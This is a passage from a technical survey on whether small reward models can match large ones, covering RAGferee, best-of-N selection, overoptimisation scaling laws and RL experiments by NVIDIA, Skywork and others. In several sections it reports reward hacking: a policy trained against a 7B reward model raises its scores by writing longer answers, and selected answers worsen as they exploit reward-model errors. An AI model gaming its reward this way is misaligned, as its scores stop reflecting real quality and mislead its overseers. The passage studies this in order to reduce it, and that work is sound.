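For a narrow task, a few thousand suitable pairs can be enough. In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system found. A good response must be faithful to the documents and indicate when they don't contain the answer.

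The researchers had several language models answer questions from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, using the supplied documents. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer addressed the question and whether the documents supported it. The researchers used these judgements to form 5,000 preference pairs and trained on 4,000 of them. In 10% of the pairs, a document needed for the answer was missing, and the preferred response declined to answer. Related documents often remained, which made the gap harder to notice.

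They tested the models on ContextualJudgeBench, a separate benchmark of 2,000 pairs. The "unanswerable" column covers questions that the documents don't answer, so the correct response is to decline.

| Model | Parameters | Training pairs | Unanswerable | Overall | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFRJudge, generative | 70B | 680,000 | 32.4 | 51.4 | 25 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 8B | 80,000 | 8.0 | 59.4 | 50 |
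| Skywork v0.2 | 27B | 80,000 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 50 |
| RAGferee, Qwen2.5 | 7B | 4,000 | 66.4 | 70.0 | 50 |
| RAGferee, Mistral Nemo | 12B | 4,000 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 50 |
| RAGferee, Qwen2.5 | 14B | 4,000 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 50 |
| RAGferee, Mistral Small | 24B | 4,000 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 50 |

Coman and colleagues report that their RAGferee models surpass reward models with 70B or more parameters, but the scores are not directly comparable. As on JudgeBench, the generative SFRJudge gets credit only if it is right in both answer orders, while the RAGferee models score each answer separately. Averaged over the two orders, SFRJudge's accuracy could be from 51.4% to 75.7%, depending on how often it was right in only one order. The top of that range is improbable but slightly above the best RAGferee score, so the size of the small models' lead is unknown.

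The reported 15.5-point improvement is over Skywork's 27B model, which was evaluated with the same kind of test. Almost half of the improvement comes from unanswerable questions, and another quarter from conciseness in question answering. Both Skywork models did much worse than guessing on unanswerable questions. Their general preference data had apparently taught them to favour an answer over a refusal, and 4,000 specialised pairs largely corrected this. The specialised data did not improve every skill, as the 24B model still scored 4.4 points below Skywork's 27B model on the completeness of summaries.

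The models needed the documents in their training examples. When Coman and colleagues removed them, the four models scored only 52 to 57%, below the general Skywork models. Size mattered much less than having the right data. Moving from the 7B to the 14B Qwen2.5 model added 2.2 points, while even the 7B version scored 10.3 points more than Skywork's 27B model. As with SynPref-40M, a much larger language model supplied the judgements behind the labels. RAGferee is therefore good evidence that small models can learn a specialised standard, but not that they can do so without a large model's help.

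## Small and large reward models in use: best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, larger reward models seem harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained one policy with reward models ranging from 7B to 72B parameters. The 72B model gave the best results, while the 7B model raised scores partly by making answers longer. Comparisons between developers show no such pattern. In a test with human voters, the policy trained with a 340B reward model did worse than one trained with the 8B ArmoRM.

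### How rare errors become common

Best-of-N selection returns the answer that the reward model scores highest, so one badly overrated answer is enough to displace better ones in the sample. On a benchmark, the same error affects only one comparison.

Suppose that 2% of a language model's answers are wrong but have some feature, such as impressive formatting, that earns them a higher score than any other answer. Of the rest, 30% are correct, and the reward model always scores these above the ordinary wrong ones. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated one:

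$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.98^N\,(1 - 0.7^N)$$

The table compares this reward model with one that overrates only 1% of answers.

| N | 2% overrated | 1% overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 30% |
| 4 | 70% | 73% |
| 8 | 80% | 87% |
| 16 | 72% | 85% |
| 32 | 52% | 72% |
| 64 | 27% | 53% |

On random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the two reward models would score 97.2% and 98.6%. A benchmark would barely distinguish them, but their results in best-of-N selection differ by 20 points at N = 32. Results with both models also get worse beyond N = 8 because of overoptimisation.

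Reinforcement learning can make this worse because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the share of overrated answers can grow with every update. Sampling more answers leaves that share at 2%. The policy may also start to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such answers.

### The first measurements of overoptimisation by size

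Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimization depends on reward model size. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to label preference pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Because the 6B model could score any answer, they could see when its "true" score fell while a smaller model's score kept rising.

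They measured how far selection or training had moved the answers from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). For best-of-N, the divergence is about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is 1.35 at N = 16 and 1.58 at N = 32. The true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

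Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation reverses it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak's distance from the starting policy and its height. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size and that larger reward models reached higher true scores.

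This evidence is well controlled, since reward models of every size learned from the same labeller. But the largest of them had 3 billion parameters, which now counts as small, and the labeller was a 6B reward model, which is an imperfect substitute for people.

### Best-of-N selection with Skywork's models

Skywork's V2 models select well for their size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these averages over helpfulness and harmlessness on RMB's best-of-N set.

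| Model | Parameters | RMB best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 68.8 |
| | 1.7B | 72.1 |
| | 4B | 74.9 |
| | 8B | 76.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 1B | 70.6 |
| | 3B | 75.3 |
| | 8B | 82.5 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama | 8B | 58.7 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 | 27B | 61.5 |
| RM-R1, writes its reasoning | 32B | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | Not published | 66.1 |

The 0.6B model beats Skywork's earlier 27B model by 7.3 points, so the new data more than made up for a backbone 45 times smaller. Within the V2 series, each doubling in size still adds about 2 points for Qwen3 models and 4 for Llama models. RMB's GPT-4 labels may account for part of the V2 models' lead over the others.

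PPE's best-of-N curves are closer to real use, because all 32 candidates for a prompt come from the same language model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues plotted them for five tasks. The answers selected by every V2 model kept improving as N grew, except that the 1.7B model's answers did not improve on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size alone can't explain this, since the 0.6B model's answers did improve. GPQA is also hard for reward models in general. The best one that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 chose the correct answer in only 59% of GPQA pairs. With a signal this weak, the flat curve could be partly due to chance.

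Several of those older reward models overoptimised on MBPP Plus, a set of short programming problems, where their selected answers got worse as N grew. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model also did poorly there, choosing the correct program in 49% of pairs, compared with 74% for the 8-billion-parameter OffsetBias model. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel was right in only 31%. If it favours longer answers, as its name suggests, the longer program was usually the wrong one, and a reward model with a length bias would do badly at any size.

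### NVIDIA's test of size in reinforcement learning

Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the effect of reward model size most directly. They used each of their four reward models, from 7B to 72B parameters, to train the same policy, the reasoning model AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B.

The training recipe was also the same. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and the reward model scored them. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

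$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An update makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between reward models. The recipe had no KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep the policy close to its starting version.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user questions. They also calculated a style-controlled score, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7B model scored much higher without the adjustment than with it. Answer length probably explains this gap. The training curves show that the policy earned higher rewards from the 7B model by writing longer answers,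 while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

The policy trained with the 72B model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. If that means percentage points, the difference is about one problem. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. The training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, so any gain in those areas was a side effect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) found a similar pattern with older models, where a larger reward model improved mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference in other areas.

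NVIDIA's results are good evidence that larger reward models can reduce reward hacking, but it is uncertain by how much. Wang, Lee and colleagues tested one policy, presented most of the results as curves, and did not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

### Making a 7B reward model usable

Smaller reward models also made NVIDIA's training less stable. In early experiments with the 7B reward model, the policy eventually collapsed, and Wang, Lee and colleagues delayed this with three safeguards. They added a small KL penalty and limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which reduces the effect of extreme scores. They also averaged the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, so that long answers no longer counted for more than short ones. The table gives results for the best version of the policy saved before the collapse.

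| Safeguards with the 7B reward model | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged by answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Averaging the loss by answer raised both ArenaHard scores. Limiting the rewards allowed 400 more training steps and raised the plain ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and AIME25 by 2.0. The extra training may therefore have improved the answers' style more than their content. These are single runs, so such small changes could also be noise.

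Training with the 72B reward model and a different 8B policy was stable without any of these measures, and the results were about as good or slightly better. A developer who uses a small reward model may therefore save compute on scoring but spend more time on tuning and monitoring.

Even with the 72B reward model, reinforcement learning left three policies 12 to 21 points lower on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain that the qualities people like can conflict with strict constraints. They recovered at least most of the loss in a later training stage that used an automatic checker, and suggested that a large generative reward model, which writes out a judgement, might also help. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, published in March 2026, uses one with 235 billion parameters. This choice shows that NVIDIA expected a more capable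 judge to help, but because the new model is both larger and generative, it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of writing a judgement.

### When the smaller reward model has better data

Skywork's experiments show that a small reward model can train a better policy than a larger one trained on worse data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained two policies with four of their reward models and averaged the results over two versions of ArenaHard and two similar tests.

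| Training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with Skywork v0.2, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with Skywork v0.2, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| RL with Skywork V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with Skywork V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new 4B reward model beats the old 27B one by 3.8 points with the Llama policy and 1.2 with the Qwen policy, so better data outweighed an almost sevenfold difference in size. Within each generation, however, the larger reward model always gives the better policy, by 2 to 3 points. The backbones come from different families, so size may not be the only cause.

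These results don't contradict NVIDIA's, because Skywork changed the data, which NVIDIA had held fixed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report no style-controlled scores or answer lengths for these policies, so longer answers might account for some of the gains, although the V2 models' results on RM-Bench suggest that they are less prone to rewarding length than the old ones.

Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models from several developers by using each to train a language model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers used the top one as the preferred answer and another, selected by rank, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

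| Reward model used | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

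ArmoRM and Nemotron nearly tied on RewardBench, but ArmoRM produced the better policy here. Its 17-point lead means users would choose its policy's answers about 52% of the time. Nemotron ranked last, but three other reward models were within the margin of error of it, and none of the four improved on the starting model.

Comparing reward models from the same developer removes some of the differences other than size. Athene's 70B model led its 8B model by 7 points, which is within the margin of error, and Skywork's two models were also level. InternLM2's 20B model clearly trailed its 7B model, by 31 points. Frick and colleagues don't explain this result, but differences in training could be responsible.

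The test also gave the policy little chance to exploit its reward model, because the reward model scored only a fixed set of answers from the starting model and never the new answers the policy would give during training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms may need different qualities in a reward model. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about choosing training data than about the long reinforcement learning runs in which NVIDIA saw the 7B model fail.

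### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

Among the nine reward models in that experiment, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular, high-scoring models, so the range of scores was narrow and small differences in training could easily reverse the order. The result still shows that RewardBench was a poor way to choose among the best models of 2024.

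Accuracy on PPE's user votes predicted the Arena scores better, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and those scores. With only nine models, a 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The votes in PPE and in the experiment also came from the same website, which should favour PPE as a predictor. They found that a reward model's results on its weaker prompt categories predicted the policy's score better than its average did. One likely reason is that training can exploit a weakness in any category.

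For best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues found a closer relationship. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

That figure may overstate how well the benchmark separates good reward models, because it probably includes the ones trained on reversed labels. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models with 8B backbones. The correlation across all 17 is about 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three worst. The answers also came from a fairly weak language model. The researchers tried stronger ones, but they got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice among them mattered little.

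RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less accurately. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives five of the results.

| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
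| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first two reward models scored 18 points apart on RewardBench 2 but produced equally good policies. A very low score did predict failure. Wang, Lee and colleagues report the same pattern in their own work. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always lead to the best policy. A benchmark can therefore help a developer reject bad reward models, but it is less useful for ranking good ones.

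NVIDIA's results suggest that the 3 or 4 points a 70B backbone added on RewardBench 2 matter, even though an 18-point difference had no effect in Malik and colleagues' experiments. The training conditions may explain why. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline. NVIDIA used no KL penalty, so the reward model's weaknesses had more opportunity to affect the policy. Size may therefore matter most in long or lightly constrained training, but nobody has tested this by varying both size and constraint in one experiment.

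### Matching the reward model to the policy

In Malik and colleagues' table, the reward model with the best RewardBench 2 score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Its backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shares its pretraining with the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, but not its later training. PPO with a reward model trained on the same data but built on the policy's starting checkpoint improved the policy by 6.3 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not fix the first reward model's poor PPO result.

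They conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They also found a smaller loss when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that unfamiliar prompts often made their training unstable or made it collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's training data.

Other experiments suggest that a shared lineage is not always necessary. Wang, Lee and colleagues used a reward model built on Qwen2.5 to train policies built on Qwen3, and the policies gained 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard. In Skywork's experiment, the 8B Llama reward model led the 4B Qwen3 one by 2.7 points with the Llama policy and by 2.1 with the Qwen policy. A large lineage effect should have narrowed that gap more. Both teams trained their policies on prompts from preference data similar or identical to the reward model's,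 which may have helped.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own backbone, rather than download that model. This advice favours small reward models, because a developer may need a new one for each policy. Retraining an 8B model takes much less compute and memory than retraining a 70B one, and LoRA would reduce the memory further.

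### Where a small reward model saves most

A large reward model adds less computation to the training of a reasoning policy than its size suggests. In NVIDIA's recipe, the reward model processes the final answer but not the reasoning before it. Suppose an 8B policy generates 5,000 tokens, and the prompt and final answer together total 1,000. Generating the tokens takes about 80 trillion operations, and training on them takes another 240 trillion, at six per parameter per token. Scoring the answer takes 144 trillion operations with a 72B reward model and 14 trillion with a 7B one, so using the larger model increases total computation by about 39%.

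Best-of-N selection in a live service requires scoring several answers for every request. If an 8B language model writes 16 answers of 500 tokens each to a 100-token prompt, generating them takes about 128 trillion operations. Scoring them takes another 134 trillion with a 7B reward model, or 1,380 trillion with a 72B one. A small reward model therefore saves the most computation in best-of-N selection, where benchmark scores also predict its performance better.
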